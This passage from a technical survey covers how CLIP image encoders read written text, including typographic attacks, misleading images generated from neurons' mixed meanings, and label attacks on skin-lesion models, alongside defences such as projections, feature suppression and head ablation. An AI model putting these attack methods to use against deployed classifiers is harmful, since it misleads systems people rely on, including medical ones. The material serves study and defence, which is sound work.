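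For an apple with a note on it, a heat map for "iPod" should be brightest over the note. This would show which patches add evidence for the wrong answer to the class token, but the evidence may have originated in other patches. By the last four layers, attention has already moved information between patches many times, so the vector at a patch of apple skin could contain information about the note beside it.

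### Neurons that act through the heads

The direct contributions leave out most of what neurons do, since a neuron that fires at a patch can affect the embedding only through later heads. The same three researchers followed this route in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They define the second-order effect of a neuron as everything it contributes by way of exactly one later attention head. If the neuron has activation *p*ᵢ at position *i* and adds its output to the residual stream along a fixed direction *w*, the effect on the embedding is

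$$\phi(I)=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\underbrace{p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}(I)}_{\text{depends on the image}}\;\underbrace{P\,W^{\ell',h}w}_{\text{fixed}}$$

Suppose a neuron responds to the word "iPod" with an activation of 2 at one patch, and a later head gives that patch a weight of 0.3. This path then adds 0.6 times a fixed vector to the image embedding. Comparing that vector with the text embeddings of phrases would show what it stands for.

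An alternative is to change a neuron's activation and measure how the output changes. The researchers found this less informative, because many neurons carry similar information and later layers partly compensate for a missing neuron. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing the activation of every neuron in layer 9 with its average left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. Replacing only the neurons' second-order effects with their averages left it at 29.6%, partly because this method doesn't let later layers compensate. The second-order method is useful for finding what neurons contribute, but it exaggerates how much the model depends on them.

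The largest second-order effects came from layers 8 to 10 of the model's 12, just before the heads with the largest direct effects. Each later head has its own matrix, so a neuron's effect could point in many directions. Keeping only one direction per neuron still preserved almost all of the accuracy, although that direction accounted for only about half of the variance.

#### Images built from a neuron's unrelated meanings

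The team described each neuron's direction as a weighted sum of up to 128 words or phrases. Many neurons combine largely unrelated things. One neuron's top words include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", so pictures of boats and pictures of cars can push the embedding in the same direction.

They used such overlaps to generate misleading pictures. For a choice between two classes, they took the 100 neurons that most affected the choice and listed the words that these neurons linked to the wrong class. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined some of these words with the right class, without naming the wrong one, and an image generator drew the scenes. The team removed pictures that lacked the right object or contained the wrong one. The table shows how many of 100 pictures fooled the classifier, averaged over three runs:

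| Object shown | Wrong answer | Random neurons | Words similar to the class difference | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog | deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird | frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship | truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship | automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The attack fails most of the time, but it usually does clearly better than the alternatives, so the descriptions of the neurons must be at least partly accurate. The bird result is the weakest, because its three runs varied by more than the difference between 5.0 and 8.0.

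As in typographic attacks, the object in these pictures stays visible while something else in the scene pushes the embedding towards another class. Some of the pictures may also contain writing, because the instructions to the language model suggested representing a place name by putting the object next to a sign with the name on it. The paper doesn't report results separately for pictures with signs.

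The second-order method also misses any neuron that works by changing the attention weights, because it treats those weights as fixed. This matters for reading text, since a neuron that detects letters might contribute little to the embedding itself but cause later heads to attend to the note. The researchers left such neurons for future work.

### Neurons and heads in CLIP's ResNets

CLIP's ResNets don't allow a sum over all layers, because a ReLU follows each addition and its output isn't the sum of separate parts. The last step still works. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the embedding into contributions from pairs, each consisting of one neuron in the last convolutional block and one head of the attention pooling layer. If *x*ᵢₙ is the activation of neuron *n* at position *i*, the pair contributes

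$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^{h}(I)\,x_{in}(I)\Big)\,W^{n,h}$$

where *W* is a fixed vector for the pair.

Goh and colleagues found their multimodal neurons in the same layer. The simplified formula for attention pooling had a single set of weights, so such a neuron always pushed the embedding in one direction, whether it fired for a spider or for the written word "spider". The real layer has many heads (48 in RN50x16, the model that Bu and Gandelsman mainly studied), each with its own weights and its own vector for the neuron. If some heads attend more to writing and others more to objects, the same neuron can push the embedding in different directions for the word and the animal. Bu and Gandelsman didn't compare objects with written words, so whether this happens is unknown.

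Approximating every neuron's contribution by its main direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave 70.0%. Accuracy stayed at 70.7% with one direction per neuron-head pair, which is expected because the formula makes each pair's contribution a number times a fixed vector. The drop with one direction per neuron is more informative, because it shows that the heads send the same neuron's activity in different directions.

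Most neuron-head pairs have little effect on accuracy. When the team kept the 20% with the largest contributions and replaced the rest with their averages, the model lost only about 5% of its accuracy. Some pairs also seem to have a narrower meaning than their neuron. For example, neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 contributes most for images of clothing with butterflies on it. The top phrases for head 21 as a whole are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which don't suggest butterflies or clothing. Bu and Gandelsman argue that a model has far fewer heads than concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. Splitting heads into pairs reduces this problem, but they report that many pairs still respond to unrelated things.

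### Transformers other than CLIP

Networks without a text encoder lack a shared image-text space in which to describe their components in words. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, worked around this for DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. Their program follows the computation backwards from the output, splitting the output into contributions from components until it reaches a non-linear step. They then train a linear map for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to roughly CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions more than others could make a minor part of a component's output look like its main role.

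The mapping to CLIP only partly preserves the labels. DeiT has its own ImageNet classifier, so the team could label its components both directly and through CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the top ten class names were identical, compared with 8% when the team used a single map for all components.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component often encoded several properties, such as colour, shape and location, and that several components often encoded the same property. They therefore scored each component on each property instead of assigning it a single role. To compute a score, they described the property with a few phrases (such as "sea", "beach" and "forest" for location) and projected both the component's contribution and the whole embedding onto the space these phrases span. The score is the correlation between the two projections across images.

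They tested the scores on a new version of Waterbirds, from which they had removed backgrounds that already contained birds. In each model, they replaced the outputs of the ten components most specific to location with their averages. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, including from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 50.7% to 74.4% in a CLIP ViT-B/16. Doing the same with hand-picked heads had raised accuracy in a CLIP model of that size only from 45.6% to 57.5%, but on a different set of images. Ranking components by a score may work better than reading lists of phrases to decide which heads have a role.

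Written text was not among the eight properties they scored, but the same method could rank all of CLIP's late heads by it, using phrases about letters, words and signs. The ranking would include heads like head 4 of layer 21, which seem to represent letters along with several other things. It would still measure only direct contributions, and only what the chosen phrases capture.

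## Learned directions and sparse features that separate reading from seeing

Researchers can learn directions in CLIP's embedding space from examples, such as the same photographs with and without writing on them, whereas TextSpan describes directions with phrases. A learned direction may separate reading from seeing even if every neuron and attention head does some of both.

### Matching pictures of words

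Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first measured how similar CLIP's image embeddings of a written word are to those of the thing it names. Instead of using the text encoder, they represented each class by a picture of its name on a white background and matched photographs to these pictures with the image encoder of a ViT-B/32. This method correctly classified 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of those in Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene. Guessing would get 0.1% and 0.3%, so the embeddings of a playground and of the written word "playground" have something in common. But the same model gets 56.7% and 37.3% when the text encoder is used for the class names, so the overlap is limited.

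The team also rendered 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as images and had CLIP match each image to its text among all 20,000 strings. CLIP matched 61.8% of the images correctly, compared with 76.4% for real English words. CLIP could not have learned meanings for random strings from captions, so the image embedding must contain a good deal of information about the letters themselves. This is consistent with the typographic neurons that Goh and colleagues found in a ResNet.

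### One projection that spells and one that forgets

If the embedding contains both meaning and spelling, it may be possible to keep one and drop the other. Materzyńska and colleagues trained two matrices to do this without changing CLIP. Each matrix *W* reduces the 512 numbers of an embedding to *k* numbers, which CLIP then uses to compare images and texts.

The training data consist of sets of five items: an ImageNet photograph *p*, its class name *c*, a picture *w* of some string, the same string as text *t*, and the photograph with the string printed on it, *q*. Write ℓ for CLIP's contrastive loss on pairs of projected embeddings. Three kinds of pair belong together for a viewer who ignores writing, and three for one who only reads:

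$$L_{\text{see}}=\ell(p,c)+\ell(q,c)+\ell(q,p),\qquad L_{\text{read}}=\ell(w,t)+\ell(q,w)+\ell(q,t)$$

The full losses for the two matrices are then

$$L_{\text{spell}}=L_{\text{read}}-L_{\text{see}}+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{forget}}=L_{\text{see}}-L_{\text{read}}+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

Because of the minus sign, training favors a matrix that does poorly at the unwanted task. In their final versions, the researchers kept only one of the three subtracted terms because this worked better.

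The last term makes the rows of *W* close to unit length and at right angles to one another. *W* then keeps the part of the embedding that lies along *k* directions, without stretching it, and discards the rest. With *k* = 512, *W* could only rotate the space, which would leave cosine similarities unchanged, so it can improve on CLIP only by discarding dimensions. Spelling worked best with *k* = 64, and the researchers used *k* = 256 for forgetting.

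These are the results on validation data, in per cent, with strings that the matrices had not seen in training:

| Task | CLIP | Spelling projection | Forgetting projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photograph with a string on it to class name | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Picture of a real word to the word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Picture of a nonsense string to the string | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |
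| Photograph with a real word on it to the word | 62.6 | 90.3 | 0.2 |

The spelling projection recognises text better than CLIP but recognises almost no objects. The forgetting projection recognises almost no text, but printed text still lowers its object accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 24 for CLIP. It also loses 6 points on clean photographs.

Removing the orthogonality term lowered the forgetting projection's accuracy on clean photographs from 50.4% to 12.9%, and the spelling projection's accuracy on pictures of real words by about 10 points. The term seems to work by preserving similarities that CLIP had already learned, which a matrix trained without it can destroy.

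#### Attacked photographs and generated images

The researchers trained the matrices using only digitally rendered text, then tested the forgetting projection on their 180 photographs of objects with real written labels. The projection raised the share of photographs for which CLIP chose the object from 49.4% to 77.2%.

They also used the projections to generate images, with a program that adjusted an image step by step until its embedding matched that of a given word. For the word "peas", plain CLIP produced an image of both peas and letters, the forgetting projection produced peas without letters, and the spelling projection produced rough but legible letters. This is a demanding test because the program can exploit anything the projection responds to, including things that never appear in the training images.

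A text-recognition program checked 2,000 such images, half of them made from nonsense strings, for the requested word. It counted a word as present if at least two letters were correct and the word covered more than a tenth of the image. The spelling projection produced such words about 25 percentage points more often than plain CLIP and 55 points more often than the forgetting projection, which produced almost none. Some of the forgetting projection's images still had a texture that looked like writing, though it resembled Asian scripts more than Latin letters.

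### What a learned direction proves

The results on attacked photographs show fairly clearly that CLIP's embedding can contain information about the object even when its answer is wrong. A fixed matrix can't add that information, so when the matrix corrects the answer, the information must already have been in the embedding. Rohin Shah's argument about the labelled apple made this likely, and the projection shows it for a good share of the photographs that fooled CLIP.

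Learned directions and sparse features that separate reading from seeing don't show that CLIP has separate neurons for each. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions. A multimodal neuron for spiders pushes it along the first, and a spelling neuron pushes it along the second. A photograph of a spider gives (1, 0), and the written word "spider" gives (0.6, 0.8). Dropping the second number leaves the written word at 0.6, so the word still counts as evidence for a spider. But the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the photograph 0.8 and the word 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, because the spelling neuron's contribution cancels the multimodal neuron's.

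So the projections are compatible with Goh and colleagues' finding that one unit can respond to a thing and its name. (The two teams also studied different networks, a ViT-B/32 and a ResNet.) The cancellation works only if something else in the embedding distinguishes the word from the thing. It also has to work for thousands of words at once, which may be why printed strings still lower the forgetting projection's score by 10 points.

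A trained projection could also overfit its training set. Tests on new words and real labels largely rule this out for reading. Overfitting is harder to rule out for seeing, because the matrix learned to keep whatever distinguishes ImageNet classes, and the 6-point loss on clean photographs was also measured on ImageNet. The loss might be larger for other kinds of image.

The separation may not be specific to writing. With 512 dimensions, the same training might remove the colour of a border or the brightness of the background equally well. If so, its success with writing would reflect the size of the space more than how CLIP reads. One could test this by training projections to remove several such properties and comparing how much each one reduces object accuracy.

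*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate text about images. It removes a few directions related to reading and tests whether the model keeps its other abilities.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The projections treat all writing as one subspace, and someone has to decide in advance what they should separate. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from unlabelled images. It takes an internal vector *x*, computes an activation *a*ⱼ for each feature, and rebuilds the vector from the features' directions *v*ⱼ:

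$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here σ is a function such as the ReLU. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second favours using few features. Suppose a vector of length 5 is the sum of two perpendicular features with activations of 3 and 4, which gives a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing the same way as the vector would need an activation of only 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore tends to create features for combinations that occur often. The directions must have a fixed length, or the network could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A version called top-*k* drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

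This training does not label the features. To find features for text, researchers can look at the images that activate each feature most, though this method has the weaknesses already described for neurons. They can also add writing to images and see which activations rise. Even then, a feature may respond to letter-like shapes rather than to words. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* scored attention heads by how strongly their features depended on the text area. Replacing the words with scrambled glyphs gave almost the same ranking of heads in ViT-B/16, with a rank correlation of 0.978.

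### Steering and suppressing features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of a ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder has 49,152 features for a 768-dimensional vector.

To find out which features can control CLIP's output, the team set one feature at a time to a high value at every position in the image and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over images. If steering moves all the probability equally onto *n* words, the score is about *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*. A feature that makes CLIP predict "dragon" for every image scores close to 1, and the team's threshold of 0.10 corresponds to about ten words.

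In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features passed the threshold. In layer 11, the last one, 1,322 of the 12,000 features the researchers tested passed, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to one word. Steering a quarter of the features in that layer gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with 50 for a quarter of the original dimensions. However, the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, so its advantage comes from the number of features rather than how steerable each one is. The researchers also note that the extreme values used in these tests may push the network into states that no real image produces.

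Suppressing features is closer to what a defence against typographic attacks requires. Joseph and colleagues first tried this on other misleading cues. In a test in which hair colour misleads CLIP about a person's gender, switching off features for blond hair worked best in layers 7 and 8, where it raised the worst group's accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. For the misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds, the best layer was 2, with a gain of only about 2 points. When they allowed the other groups to lose up to 4 points, the gains rose to 9 points for hair colour (in layer 9) and 14 points for Waterbirds (in layer 5). Switching off random features changed almost nothing.

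#### Features for written text

For written text, the team used only the last layer, so their conclusion that middle layers are best for separating cues doesn't extend to reading. They compared clean ImageNet photographs with copies that had an attack word added, and selected every feature whose average activation was at least 1 higher on the copies. They also selected features with directions similar to these (a cosine above 0.2). They then set all 495 selected features, about 1% of the total, to zero.

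The table shows object accuracy in per cent. Defense-Prefix, by Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui (2023), is an alternative method that leaves the image encoder unchanged and trains a token to put before each class name.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Suppressing text features | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

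The researchers describe their defence as state of the art. On its own, it beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, or about one photograph out of 110. Combining it with Defense-Prefix works better on the Disentangling photographs, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors.

On those photographs, suppressing features helps about as much as the forgetting projection did (25 points compared with 28), but it lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by only 0.7 points instead of 6. The two papers' tests differ somewhat, so this comparison is rough, but removing a few hundred selected features seems to do less damage than discarding half the dimensions of the embedding.

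The selection method probably favours features that respond to writing in general. Suppose a feature activates at 10 for both tigers and the written word "tiger", and "tiger" is the attack word on one image in 100. Adding the attack words raises the feature's average activation by only 0.1, far below the threshold. The method would miss this feature, the closest counterpart of a multimodal neuron, unless its direction happened to resemble that of a selected feature. The defence can therefore succeed without showing whether the dictionary has separate features for a thing and its name.

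### Which features produce a match

An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the answer. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, therefore estimated how much each feature contributes to the similarity between an image and a text. They trained top-*k* autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token after the last layer, allowing 64 features to be active at once. The contribution of a feature is the drop in similarity *y* when its activation *a*ⱼ goes to zero, which they approximate by

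$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If we ignore the normalisation layer and treat the embedding *u* as a sum of features with unit directions *v*ⱼ, this becomes

$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big(v_j\cdot\hat{t}-y\;v_j\cdot\hat{u}\Big)$$

where *t̂* and *û* are the text and image embeddings scaled to length one. The first term in the brackets is how well the feature matches the text. The second is a correction for the feature's effect on the embedding's length. Suppose the similarity with "iPod" is 0.28, and a feature has a cosine of 0.5 with the image embedding. The correction is then 0.14. A feature that matches "iPod" at 0.30 raises the similarity, but one that matches it at only 0.10 lowers it, because it mostly pulls the embedding in other directions.

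To check these estimates, the team deleted the ten highest-scoring features one at a time and measured how quickly the similarity fell. They also started with all features off and restored the highest-scoring ones first. Gradient-based methods did best overall. Ranking features by activation alone did much worse, and in the two larger models the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the similarity or even lowered it. So the earlier concern about neuron recordings applies to these features too.

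#### Text and other unexpected cues

In ViT-L/14, some features responded to image captions, some to watermarks, and one to the letter O and the digit 0. Others responded to car logos and electronics brands. To find out when such features cause mistakes, Dreyer and colleagues looked for ImageNet photographs that matched the name of a class they didn't belong to. They flagged a feature if its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the class. They then examined the flagged features by hand and found 232 failure cases in ViT-B/16:

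| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Other misleading visual cues | 57 |
| Writing in the image | 21 |

The writing in these photographs occurred naturally, so reading can mislead CLIP without an attacker. But reading accounts for only 9% of the cases, and the first two rows concern the meaning of class names more than the image encoder. The proportions could also differ outside ImageNet.

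The team used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well CLIP distinguished real members of a class from the misleading images. For the cases with writing, longer class descriptions and sentence templates together raised the area by 0.117 (standard error 0.033). Templates alone raised it by 0.063 ± 0.033, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that a longer text is less similar to a short written word because the word makes up a smaller part of it. Linear classifiers trained on image embeddings did better than class names on the cases with writing, but they relied more on other misleading cues.

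In a CLIP model for skin lesions, one such cue was a red or pink background. Two of the features that contributed most to a linear classifier's "not melanoma" answers responded to it. Making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The team then trained a new classifier on embeddings with random amounts of "red" added, and the drop on melanomas shrank from about 21 points to 5. This is stronger evidence than the 21 cases with writing, where the researchers scored features and judged images by eye but didn't remove the words.

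The feature labels also depend on a second CLIP model, which compared each feature's top images with a list of class names. That model may read the writing in those images, so it could label a feature for the printed word "tiger" as a feature for tigers.

Both studies looked for text features in the last layer, after attention heads had moved information about the written word to the class token. These features can show what information reached the token, but not which heads moved it there. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* also trained a single dictionary on all the heads in a layer and found that its features mixed the heads almost at random, so its main method encodes each head separately.

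## Switching off the attention heads that read text

If certain attention heads carry the written word to the class token, switching them off should let CLIP name the object again. *Dyslexify*, by Lorenz Hufe, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, tested this on five OpenCLIP vision transformers. Two later papers from one group at the University of Virginia ran similar tests on the same models but used different criteria to identify the text-reading heads. In all three papers, switching off a small share of the heads corrected many of the errors and barely affected how CLIP classified ordinary photographs. Only *Dyslexify* measured how much of its reading ability the model lost.

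### When the word reaches the class token

Hufe's team made test images by printing the name of a wrong class at a random place on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to classify the object and the other to classify the printed word.

The probe for the word had low accuracy in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and was over 99% accurate in every model by the last layer. The probe for the object improved gradually.

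The abrupt rise shows when information about the word reaches the class token, but the image patches that contain the word may represent it well before then. The probe also had to distinguish only 100 printed words, so it could have succeeded by using spelling alone.

The team also compared the class token before and after each block. Attention blocks usually made both the object and the word easier for a probe to recover, and MLPs usually made them harder. The attention result is expected, because the word can reach the class token only through attention. In ViT-B, the number of principal components that cover 95% of the class token's variance also tended to fall after an MLP, especially in layers 3 to 7, though it rose after some MLPs, such as those in layers 9 and 11. The researchers suggest that MLPs compress or discard information, but MLPs could also be putting it into a form that a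 linear probe can't use.

### Finding heads by where they look

*Dyslexify* looks for text-reading heads by how much attention they pay to text. Write *A*ₜ(*x*) for the weight that a head gives to patch *t* of image *x* when it updates the class token, and *M*(*x*) for the patches that contain text. The typographic attention score is

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in M(x)}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

Each term is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on text. The denominator excludes the class token's attention to itself.

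To compute the scores, the team added words along the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. In a model with 14 rows of patches, a head that attended to all patches equally would give those two rows 1/7 of its attention, or about 14%. Most heads in ViT-B attended no more to the text than to the rest of the image, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to climb only after the layers that contain them.

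Because the words were always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom edge of any picture would also score highly. The head with the highest score in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6, does seem to respond to writing. It gave a larger share of its attention to image patches when a word was printed on the image, and this share alone distinguished attacked from clean images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887. The patches of one group of clean images also received more attention, and many of these images contained watermarks or copyright tags. The researchers suggest that the head uses the class token as an attention sink. Its attention weights must add up to one, so when an image contains no text, the weight has to go somewhere harmless.

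A high score only makes a head a candidate. The team started with the highest-scoring head and repeated these steps:

1. Switch off the next head, along with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on attacked and clean training images.
2. If accuracy on the attacked images doesn't rise, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
3. If it rises but accuracy on the clean images is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, stop. Otherwise, keep the head on the list.

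Switching off a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still updates the patch tokens, so information about the word can spread among the patches and reach the class token through another head.

This procedure selected 8 heads in ViT-B, 29 in ViT-L, 24 in ViT-H, 29 in ViT-G and 26 in ViT-bigG. The paper reports these as 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads, but its totals correspond to 12 heads per layer in every model. ViT-L/14 has 16 heads per layer, so its share should be 29 of 384, or 7.6%, rather than 10.1%.

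### How many errors the ablation corrects

The table shows object accuracy in per cent with the chosen heads switched off, and the change from the original model in percentage points. The first three columns give results for photographs of real objects with misleading labels.

| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with printed words | ImageNet-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
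| ViT-B | 68.3 (+12.0) | 85.0 (+31.1) | 72.7 (+14.5) | 66.8 (+19.9) | 75.0 (+0.6) |
| ViT-L | 71.0 (+16.6) | 60.6 (+10.0) | 76.4 (+14.5) | 72.2 (+20.3) | 79.5 (−0.2) |
| ViT-H | 68.3 (+15.2) | 72.2 (+26.7) | 70.9 (+21.8) | 75.3 (+21.3) | 83.4 (−0.3) |
| ViT-G | 62.0 (+12.0) | 67.2 (+9.4) | 71.8 (+16.4) | 68.8 (+22.1) | 82.6 (−0.7) |
| ViT-bigG | 72.9 (+11.9) | 68.3 (+20.0) | 69.1 (+21.8) | 78.6 (+16.7) | 84.7 (−0.3) |

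The team chose the heads using ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words, so the gains on the other three datasets are the better test. Those gains show that the same heads also matter for real labels.

The small drop in accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures is less informative, because the search stops before the drop reaches one point. Two datasets not used in the search, one of food and one of aircraft, are a fairer test. Accuracy on them fell by less than one point in four of the models, and by 1.2 and 1.7 points in ViT-L.

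On the pictures with printed words, the ablation recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the words. The researchers compared it with a much simpler defence, a program that detects text in the image and blurs it. Blurring did better in all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and caused almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. However, it has to run on every image, whereas the heads need switching off only once. The gap between the two methods suggests that in some models much of the word's influence remains with the chosen heads off, especially in ViT-G, where the gap was largest.

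#### Turning the attention up and down

In a further experiment, *Dyslexify* varied how much the chosen heads attend to the class token instead of switching them off. The team set this weight to a number α between 0 and 1, and scaled the weights on the patches so that they shared the rest in their original proportions:

$$A^{\alpha}=\Big[\alpha,\;(1-\alpha)\frac{A_1}{\sum_t A_t},\;\ldots,\;(1-\alpha)\frac{A_n}{\sum_t A_t}\Big]$$

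In an invented example, a head's attention is 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on the note and 0.2 on the apple. Setting α = 0.6 reduces the note's share to 0.3 and the apple's to 0.1. Setting α = 1 reduces both to 0.

Raising α weakened the attack, and at low α the probability of the attack word rose. (The caption of the paper's figure reverses this, but the equation and main text match the description here.) In one example, a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of the right answer rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

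Because the effect grows with the weight, it is unlikely to be a side effect of removing a component that the rest of the network depends on. However, the experiment reduces the heads' attention to the whole picture, not just to the writing. Removing attention to the text patches alone would show more directly that information about the word passes through these heads.

#### Skin lesions

The team also attacked WhyLesionCLIP, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L for diagnosing photographs of skin lesions, by adding the names of wrong diagnoses to the images. They chose the heads to switch off using ISIC2019, a dataset whose lesions the model had to sort into benign and malignant. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

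| Dataset | Clean | Clean, heads off | Attacked | Attacked, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 32.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 40.2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

The ablation recovered 19 of the 22 points lost to the attack on the melanoma set, but only 5 of the 16 lost on HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses. BCN20k and HAM10k aren't fully independent tests, because ISIC2019 includes images from both.

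WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays, seems to represent writing more strongly, since probes for the added words worked better on it. The researchers suggest this is because X-ray images often contain letters such as "R". This would fit the evidence that CLIP models learn to read the kinds of text in their training images.

### Attention weight or attribution

A head can attend to a note without passing on anything about what it says. Liu and colleagues therefore measure what a head takes from each patch as well as how much attention it pays. For patch *j*, let *A*ⱼ be the attention weight and *v*ⱼ the vector that the head would copy from the patch, so that the head's output is *o* = Σ*A*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. Choose a direction *u* that might stand for some concept. The patch contains *V*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ·*u* of it, and the output contains *F* = *o*·*u*. If *s*ⱼ is the head's raw score for the patch before the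 softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

This is the patch's attribution. It is positive if the patch contains more of the concept than the head's output does, in which case more attention to the patch would strengthen the concept.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a note and 0.4 to an apple. If *V* is 1 at the note and 0 at the apple, *F* is 0.6 and the note's attribution is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If *V* is 1 at both, *F* is 1 and the attribution is zero, because shifting attention between them wouldn't change the head's output. *Dyslexify*'s attention score would be 0.6 in both cases.

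To score a head, the team averages the positive attributions over the text patches, which gives *a*₊, and over the other patches, which gives *a*₋. The normalised text attribution score is

$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{a_+}{a_++a_-}$$

A score of 0.5 means that a text patch counts for as much as any other patch.

#### Random directions

Nobody knows in advance which directions stand for written words, so Liu and colleagues draw them at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output. That makes 1,024 directions for a head with 64 dimensions. They compare this to a lottery in which a few tickets win by lining up with a real concept. If each direction has a probability *p* of doing so, the number of draws *K* that gives a probability *P* of at least one success is

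$$K\geq\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 1% and *P* = 99%, for example, *K* is 459.

But the head's score is an average over all the directions, so a few winning ones would hardly change it. There is a simpler way to understand why the method works. For a random *u*, the difference *V*ⱼ − *F* follows a normal distribution around zero, with a spread proportional to the length of *v*ⱼ − *o*. The average positive attribution of a patch is therefore proportional to

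$$A_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert$$

which is the attention weight times how much the patch's content differs from the head's output. (The actual score takes the ratio for each direction before averaging, so this holds only approximately.) The method may therefore need no luck at all. This would also explain why results barely depend on the draw: over four random seeds, accuracy on RTA-100 had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points.

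Liu and colleagues score only the heads in the last 20% of layers, using 1,280 images with words added along an edge. They select every head whose score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. This takes less than a minute even for the largest model, whereas the greedy search in *Dyslexify* took over an hour for ViT-B and almost seven hours for ViT-H. They then set α to 1 in the selected heads, so the class token receives nothing from any patch.

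In ViT-H/14, four heads account for more than half of the gain from suppression. Suppressing all 15 heads that passed the usual threshold raised object accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. Only four heads passed a stricter threshold of two standard deviations, and suppressing just those four raised accuracy to 66.5%.

### A dictionary for each head

The same six researchers wrote *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, which replaces the random directions with learned features. The network that learns them resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has a separate encoder *W*ᵢ for the output *x*ᵢ of each head. A shared decoder predicts what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream:

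$$z=\sigma\big([W_1x_1,\ldots,W_hx_h]+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{o}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ keeps only the 128 largest activations. Each encoder receives the output of just one head, so every feature belongs to a single head.

The paper scores heads in two ways. One is nTAS again, with the features' directions in place of random ones. The other, the clarity score, measures how similar the *N* images that activate a feature *c* are to one another. If *e*ᵢ is the CLIP embedding of image *i*, scaled to length one,

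$$\text{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}e_i\cdot e_j$$

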